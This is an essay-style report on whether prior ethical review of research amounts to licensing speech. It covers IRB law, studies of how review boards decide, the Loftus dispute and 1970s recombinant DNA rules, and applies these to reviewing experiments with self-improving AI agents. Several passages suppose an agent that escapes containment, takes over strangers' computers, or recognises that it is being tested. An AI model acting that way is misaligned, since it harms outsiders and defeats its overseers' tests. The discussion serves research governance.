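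Hamburger replies that a government paying for a study can specify the study it wants, but may not use the payment to regulate speech in ways that the First Amendment would forbid if it acted directly. He saw two main signs that the IRB condition was regulation rather than a purchase. The condition applied to all the human-subjects research that the government supported, however harmless, and universities also had to promise to apply ethical principles to their unfunded studies. The 2018 text dropped the promise for unfunded studies, which weakens his evidence.

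Robertson wrote in 1982 that if the government gave newspapers grants for investigative reporting, it could require a publisher's ethics committee to approve the reporters' techniques. Hamburger considers this absurd. He asks readers to imagine such "Newspaper Review Boards", which would have to prevent reporters from causing anyone stress or the loss of a job. He expects readers to agree that the boards would be unconstitutional even if the newspapers consented and only the funded investigations needed approval. Most people probably would agree, but partly because of the kinds of harm the boards would have to prevent, since few people would object to a condition that reporters must not break into houses.

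Courts have rejected some conditions on research money. In *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal district court ruled that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could not constitutionally require Stanford researchers it funded to get government approval before publishing or publicly discussing preliminary results. A current dispute concerns grants that NIH has ended because of their subject. Walgrove's 2026 article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *NIH Censors Crucial Research in Alzheimer's, Kidney Disease, and More, Researchers Share*, describes a study of Alzheimer's risk factors across racial and socioeconomic groups. NIH cut off its funding after three years as "DEI-related research" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Walgrove argues that terminations like this violate the First Amendment because they target disfavored viewpoints. That argument is compatible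 with the AAUP's, since a rule that researchers must watch their subjects for side effects applies whatever the researchers expect to find.

Hamburger also argues that the federal government puts pressure on universities through state negligence law. By making IRBs the standard way to prevent research injuries, he says, it exposed any university without one to a charge of carelessness in a lawsuit. In his reply to Epstein, he calls this the most far-reaching constraint. It is also the hardest to attribute to the federal government, because fear of lawsuits makes institutions cautious about many things that no official has required. *Research Censorship on Campus*, in the New Rambler Review, supports exempting all surveys and interviews of adults but questions whether IRBs are government agencies, since their members do not work for the government and each institution appoints its own. If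 boards have turned into compliance committees, the article blames university managers.

### Whether the danger justifies licensing

Robert Levine, a physician who wrote a well-known book on regulating clinical research, complained that opponents used "prior restraint" as a rhetorical device. He pointed out that the First Amendment does not absolutely bar prior restraint, and he is right about the law as courts apply it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court named exceptions, such as preventing publication of troopships' sailing dates. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it allowed states to license films if the procedure had safeguards against censorship.

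Hamburger answers that the exceptions in Near concerned injunctions, and that films are more than words. He knows of no Supreme Court decision that squarely upheld the licensing of purely verbal speech. But he concedes that the Court describes even freedom from licensing as a presumption that other interests can outweigh. When Epstein read him as attacking IRBs as a "garden-variety form of prior restraint", Hamburger agreed that such an attack would be difficult. His own aim was to show that the Court should reconsider its doctrine, not to predict how it would rule.

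He also thinks that IRBs would fail even if courts weighed the interests on each side, because research does too little harm to justify them. In a 1970s survey of 2,384 research projects, 3% reported harmful effects, which affected 158 subjects and were mostly trivial or temporary. Levine himself concluded that being a research subject is generally not particularly hazardous. However, the studies he relied on were done after IRBs were introduced, so review may partly explain the low numbers.

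The evidence on questionnaires is more damaging to the boards. In a 1979 survey of people who chaired IRBs or sociology departments, fewer than 2% knew of a harmful question, even at second hand. Yet a quarter of the IRB chairs had refused permission for a survey because its questions were sensitive. The chairs had little experience of such harm to base their refusals on, though the refused surveys might have been the harmful ones.

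Review has also missed serious abuse. A committee reviewed the study at Willowbrook, a New York institution where researchers infected disabled children with hepatitis, and one apparently reviewed the Tuskegee study too. Both studies continued until the press reported them. Hamburger says better principles were missing. This is plausible, but it is a weak argument against review today, because boards now have the Belmont Report and a rule on consent.

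His less restrictive means include liability for negligence, government review of its own studies and grants, and licenses for particularly dangerous physical conduct, whoever engages in it. He admits that liability will not prevent every injury. Chen (2015), in *Constitutional Analysis of Research Ethics Review Laws*, takes a position between Hamburger's and Robertson's. Chen agrees that the US rule gives boards too much discretion and amounts to a content-based prior restraint, but would keep review if lawmakers confined it to protecting participants and kept boards from intruding unduly on the content of research. Drug trials would still need review, but a board could no longer refuse a survey because it finds the topic unimportant.

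### The shortage of court rulings

American courts have said very little about whether research approval amounts to licensing of speech. Nichols (2015), in *The Canadian Model*, found that most cases about IRBs came from biomedical research at hospitals, and that the few challenges scholars had brought against their universities' boards had produced no judicial opinions. Scholars rarely sue because they can make the changes their board demands and publish, instead of spending time and money fighting their own university.

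Idil Issak, a PhD student in anthropology at the University of Tennessee, sued the university in June 2025 over its treatment of her plan to interview Ethiopian domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates. The university's review board had repeatedly delayed and restricted the project, according to The College Fix, in *Student sues after U. Tennessee rejects research due to cultural appropriateness*. Her lawyers come from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that Hamburger founded, and the group's *NCLA Sues University of Tennessee* (2025) calls the approval requirement a licensing scheme. In August, its *First Amended Complaint* (2025) described the suit as an "as-applied" challenge, which means that it attacks only the way the university used the requirement against Issak. The university is public, so the First Amendment binds it directly and Issak can avoid the argument about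 federal pressure.

The University of Tennessee's *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues that the requirement targets "the risks and purpose" of a project, not speech, so the court should apply its most deferential standard. The word "purpose" may not help the university much. The purpose of an interview study is to learn from what people say, and Hamburger objects that researchers need permission because of that purpose. The university's better argument is that Issak wants to act in its name without letting it review her plans. A university that awards a doctorate can reasonably set standards for the work behind it, although that doesn't explain why a review board should do so when the student already has a dissertation committee. The College Fix reported that the case was scheduled for trial, but the university also disputes the court's jurisdiction, so the suit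 could end without a ruling on free speech.

### Three acts in computing

Suppose a computer scientist at a university writes a paper explaining how a self-improving agent could work, publishes code for one, and runs it on a network connected to the internet. Her university or a government could require approval for any of these acts.

Hamburger's objection is strongest against review of the paper. A paper consists of words and cannot cause damage until somebody reads it and decides to act on it. A board with the power to approve it would be doing the work of the Star Chamber's licensors. Even in 1979, when the US government wanted to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb, it sought an injunction against that one article rather than a requirement that every writer on physics submit manuscripts.

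The University of Pittsburgh once had a practice closer to licensing. Its senior vice chancellor for the health sciences required researchers to submit their accepted papers so that his office could check compliance with the IRB rules. In theory, he could have had a paper withdrawn. He dropped the practice after some years, by which time the manuscripts mostly complied. A similar office for papers on self-improving agents would have a harder job, because it would need to guess what readers might do with each paper. Someone who believes the method could be catastrophic if misused may still want such an office, but would have to defend a larger exception to free speech than American courts have accepted.

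Code is harder to classify, because people can read it and computers can run it. Some American courts have treated source code as speech. Code on a website does nothing until someone downloads and runs it, so its hazard, like the paper's, comes mainly from the knowledge it conveys. But code leaves the reader less work. Someone might need months to build an agent from the paper but only minutes to start a finished program.

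Hamburger thinks the government could not license the words on a film's soundtrack, but could require a license for noise above a safe volume if the rule covered all noise. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who asks whether published code contains dangerous ideas is judging speech, and the licensing objection is nearly as strong as it is for a paper. The objection is much weaker against a rule about what a program does without the reader's choice, such as copying itself to other machines as soon as someone opens it.

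Review of the live agent is the easiest to defend. The agent might take over strangers' computers or delete their files, and it would do the same damage if the scientist published nothing or had no research purpose. The government's interest in preventing that damage is unrelated to suppressing expression, so review meets O'Brien's third condition. Robertson's distinction also supports review, because the scientist may keep studying self-improvement and has to change only a dangerous method. Hamburger himself says that the First Amendment does not prevent the government from licensing dangerous activities, provided that it does not aim at researchers or speech.

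That proviso affects how a government would have to write the rule. If approval were required only for research that aims at generalizable knowledge, a company could run the same agent on the same network for another purpose without approval, and Hamburger's point about the monkeys would apply. A rule based on what the agent can do and which machines it can reach would avoid this problem.

O'Brien's fourth condition also limits what reviewers could demand. If an isolated network would give the same results, reviewers could require one. But some questions, such as how an agent behaves among real websites, may be impossible to answer on one. Refusing a live test would then prevent part of the research, and reviewers would need evidence of a serious danger to outsiders to justify the refusal.

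### The argument without the First Amendment

Much of Hamburger's argument applies only in the United States. The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private American university that reviews research on its own initiative does not violate it. Other countries have their own speech laws and ways of funding universities, and the history of English printing licenses does not determine what those laws allow.

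The moral version of the argument is that people should not need permission to ask questions, read and write, and that scholars should be as free to do so as anyone else. Columbia Law School's *The Threat to Academic Freedom on Campus* (2009) quotes Hamburger's complaint that academics "are denied the same freedom other people have to do ordinary talking". This is a claim about fairness as much as free speech, and it applies to a private university or a Canadian one as well as to a US agency. The argument also covers research that scholars never propose. In *The New Censorship*, Hamburger quotes a media historian who switched to studying the nineteenth century because nobody working on that period has to worry about the IRB.

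Without the First Amendment, however, the ban on licensing is no longer absolute, and its defenders have to weigh freedom against protection. Canada's 2010 national policy on research ethics tries to balance the two. Nichols explains that it makes academic freedom, including freedom from institutional censorship, a guiding principle for review boards. In his view, this directs boards to consider how a study will proceed and on whom, rather than the reasons for it. The policy also exempts observation in public places from review and lets researchers make minor changes without new approval. Many studies still need a board's permission, though, so a follower of Hamburger could fairly say that Canada still licenses research, if less intrusively.

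The claim that research approval is licensing of speech has some force for interviews with willing adults. It has very little for experiments that run an AI agent on the open network, because nobody else is free to run software on strangers' computers without their consent, so requiring scholars to ask first doesn't take away a freedom that other people have.

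## Experiments on how reviewers decide

A rule that limits reviewers to considering a method's dangers works only if they follow it. Psychologists have tested whether real boards treat a proposal differently because its topic is politically sensitive, and whether people's standards shift when unethical proposals become rare.

### Politically sensitive proposals

Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin sent about 150 university IRBs invented proposals for studies of hiring discrimination for *Human Subjects Review, Personal Values, and the Regulation of Social Science Research* (1985). The proposals would all have treated their subjects in the same way, but some asked politically charged questions, such as whether employers practiced "reverse discrimination" against white applicants. The proposals also varied in how serious their ethical problems were, so the researchers could separate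 the effect of political sensitivity from that of ordinary ethical faults.

Boards refused the sensitive proposals about twice as often as the others, and the main reason they gave was the possible political impact of the findings. Under federal rules, boards were already supposed to leave such effects out of their assessment of risk. This is fairly direct evidence that boards exceeded their remit, although even the Good Science Project essay, which is very critical of IRBs, calls it tentative.

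The boards usually gave political reasons for their decisions, although they could have written down a concern about risk. Risks can differ even when the treatment is identical, since a company that a study exposes for racial discrimination probably has more to lose than one shown to prefer tall applicants.

The boards also disagreed with each other. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993), which Ceci co-wrote, reports that one university often approved a proposal unchanged while another in the same city amended or refused it. It also describes a survey in which psychologists weighed the costs and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who stressed the costs tended to have recent doctorates in fields such as counseling and to work in service settings, while those who stressed the benefits tended to be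 established researchers. So a board's decision may depend partly on who sits on it.

Inconsistent review can also let flawed studies through. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarizes a 1982 experiment by Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz, who sent the same three protocols to 32 IRBs at universities with medical colleges. All three had serious ethical problems, a flawed design and an incomplete consent form. Of the 22 boards that took part, a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms but disagreed about what was wrong with them.

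Ceci's experiment is forty years old, and boards may now find different topics sensitive. Its proposals were also hypothetical, which probably made refusal easier. In a 1987 survey that the National Academies also summarize, political science departments reported that boards had cleared 159 protocols unchanged, cleared 22 after changes, and refused none. A teaching hospital's board also refused none of the 168 new protocols it considered in a year, though it deferred 13, and the researchers dropped four of those. Real researchers can answer objections, revise their plans, or avoid topics they expect to cause trouble. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often boards refuse research, but a better one to whether the topic affects their decisions.

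### When unethical proposals become rare

Prevalence-induced concept change occurs when people change what they count as an example of something because they start to see it more or less often. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, first demonstrated it with colored dots. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This also happened when the experimenters warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it.

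This shift is sensible for some concepts. A shopper who can't find a yellow banana may reasonably accept a speckled one as ripe. But a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen, and a review board presumably shouldn't refuse a study because the other studies that month were better.

In the last of the seven experiments, 84 Harvard students played the role of IRB members. Each read 240 short proposals and pressed a key to approve or reject each one. Several hundred other people had already rated the proposals on a seven-point scale, from definitely not allowing the study to definitely allowing it, and the experimenters used the average ratings to sort them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical groups. In one ethical proposal, participants would list cities they would like to visit. In an ambiguous one, researchers would give people a plant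 that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. In an unethical one, researchers would ask people to lick frozen human feces.

For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, the share stayed at a third for the first 96 proposals, then fell to about 4%. Levari and colleagues compared the first 48 decisions with the last 48. Students who saw a steady mix were as likely to reject ambiguous proposals at the end as at the beginning, but those who saw fewer and fewer unethical proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. The experimenters defined ambiguous proposals as having an average rating above the middle of the scale, so these students were increasingly rejecting studies that earlier raters had leaned toward allowing.

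The paper reports the effect as a statistical model coefficient of 5.10 (95% confidence interval 3.09 to 7.10). The coefficient measures how much the link between a proposal's rating and its chance of rejection changed over the session in one group compared with the other. The interval is far from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the coefficient doesn't translate into a percentage of extra rejections, and the paper shows the rejection rates only as curves on a graph.

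Each student in the experiment decided alone, with no training and no written definition of an unethical study. The proposals averaged 25 words, and the students couldn't ask for changes, which is what real boards usually do. Critics of IRBs have made the result sound closer to real review than it was. Morris and colleagues write that the experimenters convened "mock IRBs" whose members kept flagging the same percentage of proposals as unethical, but the paper on the experiment doesn't report that the overall percentage stayed the same. The experiment shows that judgments about whether a proposal is ethical can drift, but a trained committee that argues over a full protocol might drift less, or in a different way.

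Later studies suggest the effect is real but depends on the people and the setting. In *Human ageing is associated with more rigid concept spaces*, the journal version of *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, Devine and colleagues found that older adults' judgments shifted less than younger adults' did, for ethics as well as for colors. This matters because the students in the IRB experiment were about 21 on average, and most board members are much older. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page where researchers propose studies for replication, still lists the 2018 paper as needing collaborators for an independent replication.

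Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge colored dots and told some of them after each answer whether they were right. As blue dots became rare, people who got no feedback widened their idea of blue, as before, while those who got feedback narrowed it. Review boards get almost no such feedback on the studies they refuse.

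Knowing about the effect is apparently not enough to avoid it. Daniel Gilbert, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, said in a Harvard release carried by Medical Xpress (2018) that institutions might need a mechanism to guard against it, but that no one yet knew what would work.

### The Loftus and Guyer dispute

A dispute that began in the late 1990s shows how hard it is to detect bias in a single real case. In 1997 the psychiatrist David Corwin published a case study of "Jane Doe", who at six had accused her mother of sexual abuse. At seventeen she couldn't remember the abuse, but then recalled it during an interview. Therapists and lawyers cited the case as proof that people can repress a memory and recover it.

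Elizabeth Loftus, a memory researcher at the University of Washington, and Melvin Guyer, a psychologist and lawyer at the University of Michigan, were suspicious. Corwin had concealed Jane's identity, but they worked it out from clues he had left. With a private investigator's help, they found her parents' divorce records and interviewed her mother, stepmother and foster mother.

Guyer applied to Michigan's IRB. By Loftus's account in the Association for Psychological Science's *Perils of Provocative Scholarship*, the board first ruled that the project was exempt, then disapproved it and recommended a reprimand, which the university's research office rejected. She adds that a Michigan faculty clinician had written a critical review of the project, which was meant to find out whether another clinician had made a mistake. The Seattle Times' *Professor questions study, then others question her*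 (2003) reported instead that Michigan had given Guyer far less scrutiny than Loftus faced.

Jane complained to the University of Washington that Loftus had violated her privacy. The university seized Loftus's files and began a misconduct inquiry. According to *On Science Under Legal Assault* (Loftus, 2003), the inquiry lasted more than 21 months, although the university's limit was 120 days, and Loftus could not publish or discuss the case during that time.

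The university had reasons to look into the matter. The Seattle Times reported that Loftus had sent its IRB a proposal but ignored the board's follow-up questions once Michigan had let Guyer go ahead. John Slattery, then head of the university's research integrity office, said the board would probably not have allowed the investigation as she conducted it. It would have wanted to see her questions in advance, and probably to have Corwin's permission before she approached Jane. Jane objected to strangers tracking down her family, and Loftus had befriended Jane's mother and hoped to reunite the two. David Hodge, the dean, called the case the "grayest of the gray zones" because the rules were written mainly for medical experiments.

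A committee of three professors cleared Loftus of misconduct. The newspaper says the committee still required her to get the IRB's permission before contacting the mother again and wanted her to take an ethics class. Loftus says that only two members, both clinicians, recommended such measures and that the dean rejected their recommendations.

Loftus and Guyer finally published their findings in *Who Abused Jane Doe?* (2002). Corwin had not mentioned that a child-protection agency had looked into the original accusation and recommended no action. He conceded that he had selected his facts but said this was proper in a case study. The findings weakened a case that people were citing in court, though they didn't show that the abuse never happened.

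Michigan's reversal, if Loftus describes it correctly, fits the evidence that boards are inconsistent. It is much harder to tell whether anyone opposed the project because of its likely conclusion. A clinician may have wanted to protect another clinician's work, but Jane's privacy would have been an equally good reason to object to a project meant to confirm Corwin's account. To detect bias, we would need to know how the universities would have treated such a project. Ceci's experiment made that kind of comparison by changing the topic while keeping the treatment of subjects the same.

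The dispute is also awkward for people who want to replace prior review with penalties afterward, because research that people dislike can suffer under those too. The long silence at Washington came from a misconduct inquiry, the kind of procedure the AAUP favors. Jane then sued, and California courts threw out 20 of her 21 claims, as Loftus recounts in the Association for Psychological Science article. The remaining claim was that Loftus had misrepresented herself to the foster mother. Loftus denies this, and Loftus's insurer settled the case for $7,500.

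### What this means for reviewing AI experiments

Suppose a university sent all its AI projects to one standing committee. Nearly all would be harmless, such as a program that sorts X-rays or a comparison of two chatbots' grammar. A self-improving agent with access to the open internet might come up once a year. If the result with the Harvard students carries over, the committee would slowly lower its threshold for refusal. By its second year it might refuse a program to collect public web pages that it would have approved in its first month, even though its written standard hadn't changed. This could happen even without the fear of sanctions that drives mission creep in IRBs.

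Which projects reach the committee may therefore matter as much as how the standard is worded. A narrow trigger for review would help by keeping harmless projects away from the committee, so a larger share of the projects it saw would be dangerous. The committee would also have fewer projects to delay by mistake.

The wording of a review standard still matters. The students had only their own sense of what was ethical to go by, and reviewers' judgments probably drift more easily on whether a project is "safe" than on whether a program can send data to a machine outside the laboratory. These experiments did not test a standard as precise as the second one.

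Feedback is a less certain remedy. The university could mix in old cases with agreed answers and tell members afterward how they had done. But when given feedback, people judging whether dots were blue became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue when blue dots were rare. A committee that changed in this way would delay fewer harmless projects, but it might approve the year's one dangerous agent, which would be a much worse mistake.

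Standards could also loosen if dangerous projects became common. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more frequent instead of rarer, people became less likely to call a given dot blue. Reviewers who see risky agents every week might likewise come to regard them as normal. It would therefore be worth giving a committee some of its early cases again every year or so to see whether it still decides them the same way.

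Political sensitivity needs a different safeguard. An AI committee might dislike a project on whether chatbots can change voters' minds and describe its dislike as a concern about safety. Telling members to ignore politics may not be enough, because the boards in Ceci's experiment were already under a federal instruction to disregard political effects. But those boards did state their reasons. If an AI committee has to do so in writing, someone with the power to overturn a refusal can at least check whether the reasons concern harm from running the experiment.

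## Recombinant DNA: review of laboratory hazards in the 1970s

In the 1970s, American biologists became subject to prior review for experiments that involved no human subjects. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, most often E. coli, which copies the new DNA whenever it divides. Some strains of E. coli live in the human gut, so some biologists feared that a modified one could escape and spread disease, a hazard that came from the experiment itself rather than from the knowledge it produced.

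### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into E. coli. He postponed that part of the work after a microbiologist at another laboratory telephoned to object, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). (Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, so his histories partly concern his own decisions.) At a meeting in January 1973, a Yale researcher said that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. An IRB can check that research subjects have agreed to a risk, but a laboratory can't get consent from everyone in a city who might be exposed.

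Later that year, biologists learned of an enzyme that made it much easier to join DNA from different sources, and some of them asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. Berg led the committee. In a published letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

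The letter conceded that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay or prevent some worthwhile research. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed the pause. The pause was not yet prior review, because nobody had the power to approve or refuse an experiment. But the letter also asked NIH to write guidelines, which NIH could make a condition of its grants.

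### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precautions, each adding to the one before.

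| Estimated risk | Examples | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
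| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

The weakened bacteria were meant to die outside the laboratory, providing a second barrier if the first failed. A few experiments still had to wait, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms. Berg and his co-organizers described the risk ratings as interim and expected to raise or lower them with experience.

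Only four or five people voted against the statement. They included Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford. Lederberg had warned that detailed recommendations might become law. The group's competence was also in question. When Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, asked the members of one panel whether they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience.

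NIH used the Asilomar statement as interim rules, then issued its own guidelines on June 23, 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, much like today's biosafety levels, and separate requirements for weakened bacteria. They also required each institution to have a biohazards committee. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that the guidelines were not law, but that agencies could enforce them on researchers who took federal money. The guidelines did not bind private companies.

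The hazard ratings were educated guesses. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson joked that NIH's advisory committee had ranked "conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

### The dispute in Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a newspaper article in June 1976 and held public hearings. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Vellucci had long enjoyed confronting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he reasonably asked why the work had to take place in one of the most crowded cities in the country. When Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the work were happening in his own town, the dean said he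 would sympathize with the mayor.

In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, which it later extended. Scheffler says it halted all recombinant DNA work. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists who wanted a much wider ban, complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The group is probably right, because it was following the dispute closely and objected that P1 and P2 research was continuing.

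The council also set up a board of residents to study the risk. The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed no biologists. He explained in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that scientists disagreed about the hazards, so he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He also noted the concern about letting people with an interest in the experiments control them. The members included a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nun who worked at a hospital and an infectious disease physician. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site.

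The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. In February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to adopt these terms in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance required P3 experiments to use weakened bacteria and laboratories to check whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers. It also required a city committee to review every proposal. It banned anything more hazardous than P3 experiments with weakened bacteria, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

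### The fear of political control

Many biologists who had supported a voluntary pause were horrified by the prospect of laws. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research. For a while biology seemed likely to get a federal commission like the one for atomic energy, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but biologists lobbied furiously against it and the governor vetoed it as a restriction of academic freedom. The lobbyists included Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter. He could consistently support the pause and oppose the bill, because scientists can end a voluntary pause as soon as they learn that it is unnecessary, while a statute stays in force until legislators change it.

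Lederberg (1977) told Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the main bill, that if every town reopened the debate, researchers would never know how to comply. He also complained that people were bringing in issues unrelated to infection. In another letter, Lederberg (1977) mocked the "anti-Frankensteinian crusade" by imagining a rule that hospitals must keep every patient with an undiagnosed illness in P2 containment, in case the illness started a pandemic. The comparison shows that people tolerate larger risks of infection elsewhere only if the laboratory risk is in fact smaller, which was the point in dispute.

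Supporters of limits had a good reply to the demand for self-regulation. In an open letter given to participants at Asilomar, Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. Sullivan made a similar point about self-interest. The Cambridge board later provided some evidence that outsiders could be trusted with the decision, since its members had no stake in the research, listened to the arguments and allowed it. But the fear of politicians had some basis. The council's moratorium had passed by only one vote, and New York's bill failed only when it reached the governor. Kennedy's legislation died in a House committee partly because two of the chairs responsible for it disliked each other.

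Fredrickson answered that federal guidelines protected research. By 1976 the voluntary agreement was weakening, and some communities were threatening to regulate or ban the work if NIH did not act. On this view, biologists would have faced something worse without moderate review. Cambridge regulated the work anyway, but its ordinance started from the NIH guidelines, and without them the city might have found it harder to agree to lift the moratorium.

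### Why the complaints faded

Complaints about academic freedom were loud in 1977, but they don't seem to have lasted as the complaints about IRBs have. One likely reason is that the rules applied based on the source of the DNA, the organism that received it or the size of the culture. Reviewers didn't have to judge whether a research question was worthwhile or its answer would be welcome, so a biologist studying a toad's genes met the same requirements whatever they hoped to find.

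The requirements also rose with the estimated risk, so a biologist doing P1 work needed little more than ordinary good practice. NIH relaxed the rules as evidence came in. By April 1977, Berg and other early advocates of caution had concluded that their original concerns were greatly overstated, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. That June, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, pooled what they knew about K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli, and found it very unlikely that anyone could turn it into an epidemic germ. NIH's revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, exempted many experiments, lowered containment for others and included a procedure for further changes. By contrast, HHS tightened its treatment of exempt surveys in 1995 without any evidence that surveys had become more dangerous.

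The burden was still considerable. NIH had issued the 1976 guidelines without a way to revise them, and Fredrickson admits that within six months they clearly needed revision. The revision took thirty months, including two rounds of public hearings. In the meantime, researchers needed NIH's approval to change an ongoing project, which particularly irked them. According to Gizmodo, Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor, New York, because of the controversy.

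A case at the University of California, San Francisco, shows how such rules can make research less safe. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich and his colleagues cloned the rat gene for insulin, using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier, which Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, describes as technically inferior and less safe. The mistake delayed the group by only a couple of months, but, as with the linguist's consent forms, following the procedure did nothing for the people it was supposed to protect.

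Federal relaxation also did not automatically take effect locally. Under the Cambridge ordinance, if NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, the city's committee still had to approve the lower level. By 2024, around ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules, although Scheffler finds that these were mostly a response to companies, which came to value the rules as a source of stability. NIH's own committee expanded its scope in the 1980s to include the use of DNA to treat patients, but NIH (1996) later proposed to end the committee's approval of individual experiments of this kind.

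The three features of the rules therefore explain only part of the difference from IRBs. Biologists had also written most of the guidelines themselves, and rules from one's own profession are easier to accept than rules from a committee of strangers. Biologists were also lucky that the Falmouth meeting did not find that K-12 could easily become dangerous. If it had, NIH could not have relaxed the rules so much, and biologists might still object to them.

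### The questions that scientists left out

Some critics thought the debate was too narrow. Science for the People's open letter was not formally discussed at Asilomar, and the group complained in *Gene Implantation* that almost everyone there was a research director. Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who sat on the Cambridge board, later criticized the choice of participants, the limits on what they could discuss and the treatment of dissent. The Cambridge board said the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were outside its remit.

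The criticism of the guest list seems right, partly because a broader group might have produced looser rules, though the critics might not have liked that reason. Fredrickson thought the biologists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted more experts on infection, who understood how unlikely an epidemic from K-12 was.

Leaving the wider questions out of the review is easier to defend. If the Cambridge board had ruled on whether humanity should engineer genes, it could have refused a safe experiment because it disliked where the knowledge might lead. The board would then have been reviewing the hazard of the knowledge, and the scientists' complaints about political control would have been much stronger. Still, people need somewhere else to argue about such questions, and Asilomar's organizers did not provide it. Krimsky conceded that a more open meeting might have lost control of the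 issues.

### How far the comparison with computing holds

Physical containment carries over fairly well to AI experiments. A computer scientist can test a self-improving agent on machines with no outside connection, much as a biologist works behind an air lock. Weakened bacteria are harder to imitate. A programmer could make the agent depend on a file that exists only in the laboratory, but an agent that rewrites its own code might remove the dependence. Biologists also rarely had to release a bacterium to find out what a gene did, whereas computer scientists can't answer every question about an agent by testing it on an isolated network.

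Biologists also knew something about the organisms they used. The Asilomar statement could refer to existing federal classes of dangerous germs, and laboratories around the world had used K-12 for decades, so evidence about that strain was useful to thousands of later experiments. Evidence that one AI system is harmless is much less useful for judging its successor, and a self-improving agent may become a different system during the test.

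The last difference is how people measure risk. Biologists in 1975 had no good numbers either, but they broadly agreed on what to look for, such as whether the bacteria survived in the gut and passed their DNA to other bacteria. Researchers could test both, and the results gave NIH a reason to loosen the rules. Computer scientists can likewise test whether an agent can reach an outside machine. It is harder to test whether the agent would try, because a capable agent, unlike a bacterium, might recognize the experiment. A university that started with strict rules for agents could struggle to say what evidence would justify relaxing them.

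## Voluntary and compulsory review of cryptography research

During the same years that people worried a recombinant DNA experiment might go wrong, the US government tried to control research in cryptography. Cryptographers study how to encrypt messages, which means scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them, and how to break encryption. The research itself could hurt nobody, but officials feared what foreign governments would do with the results.

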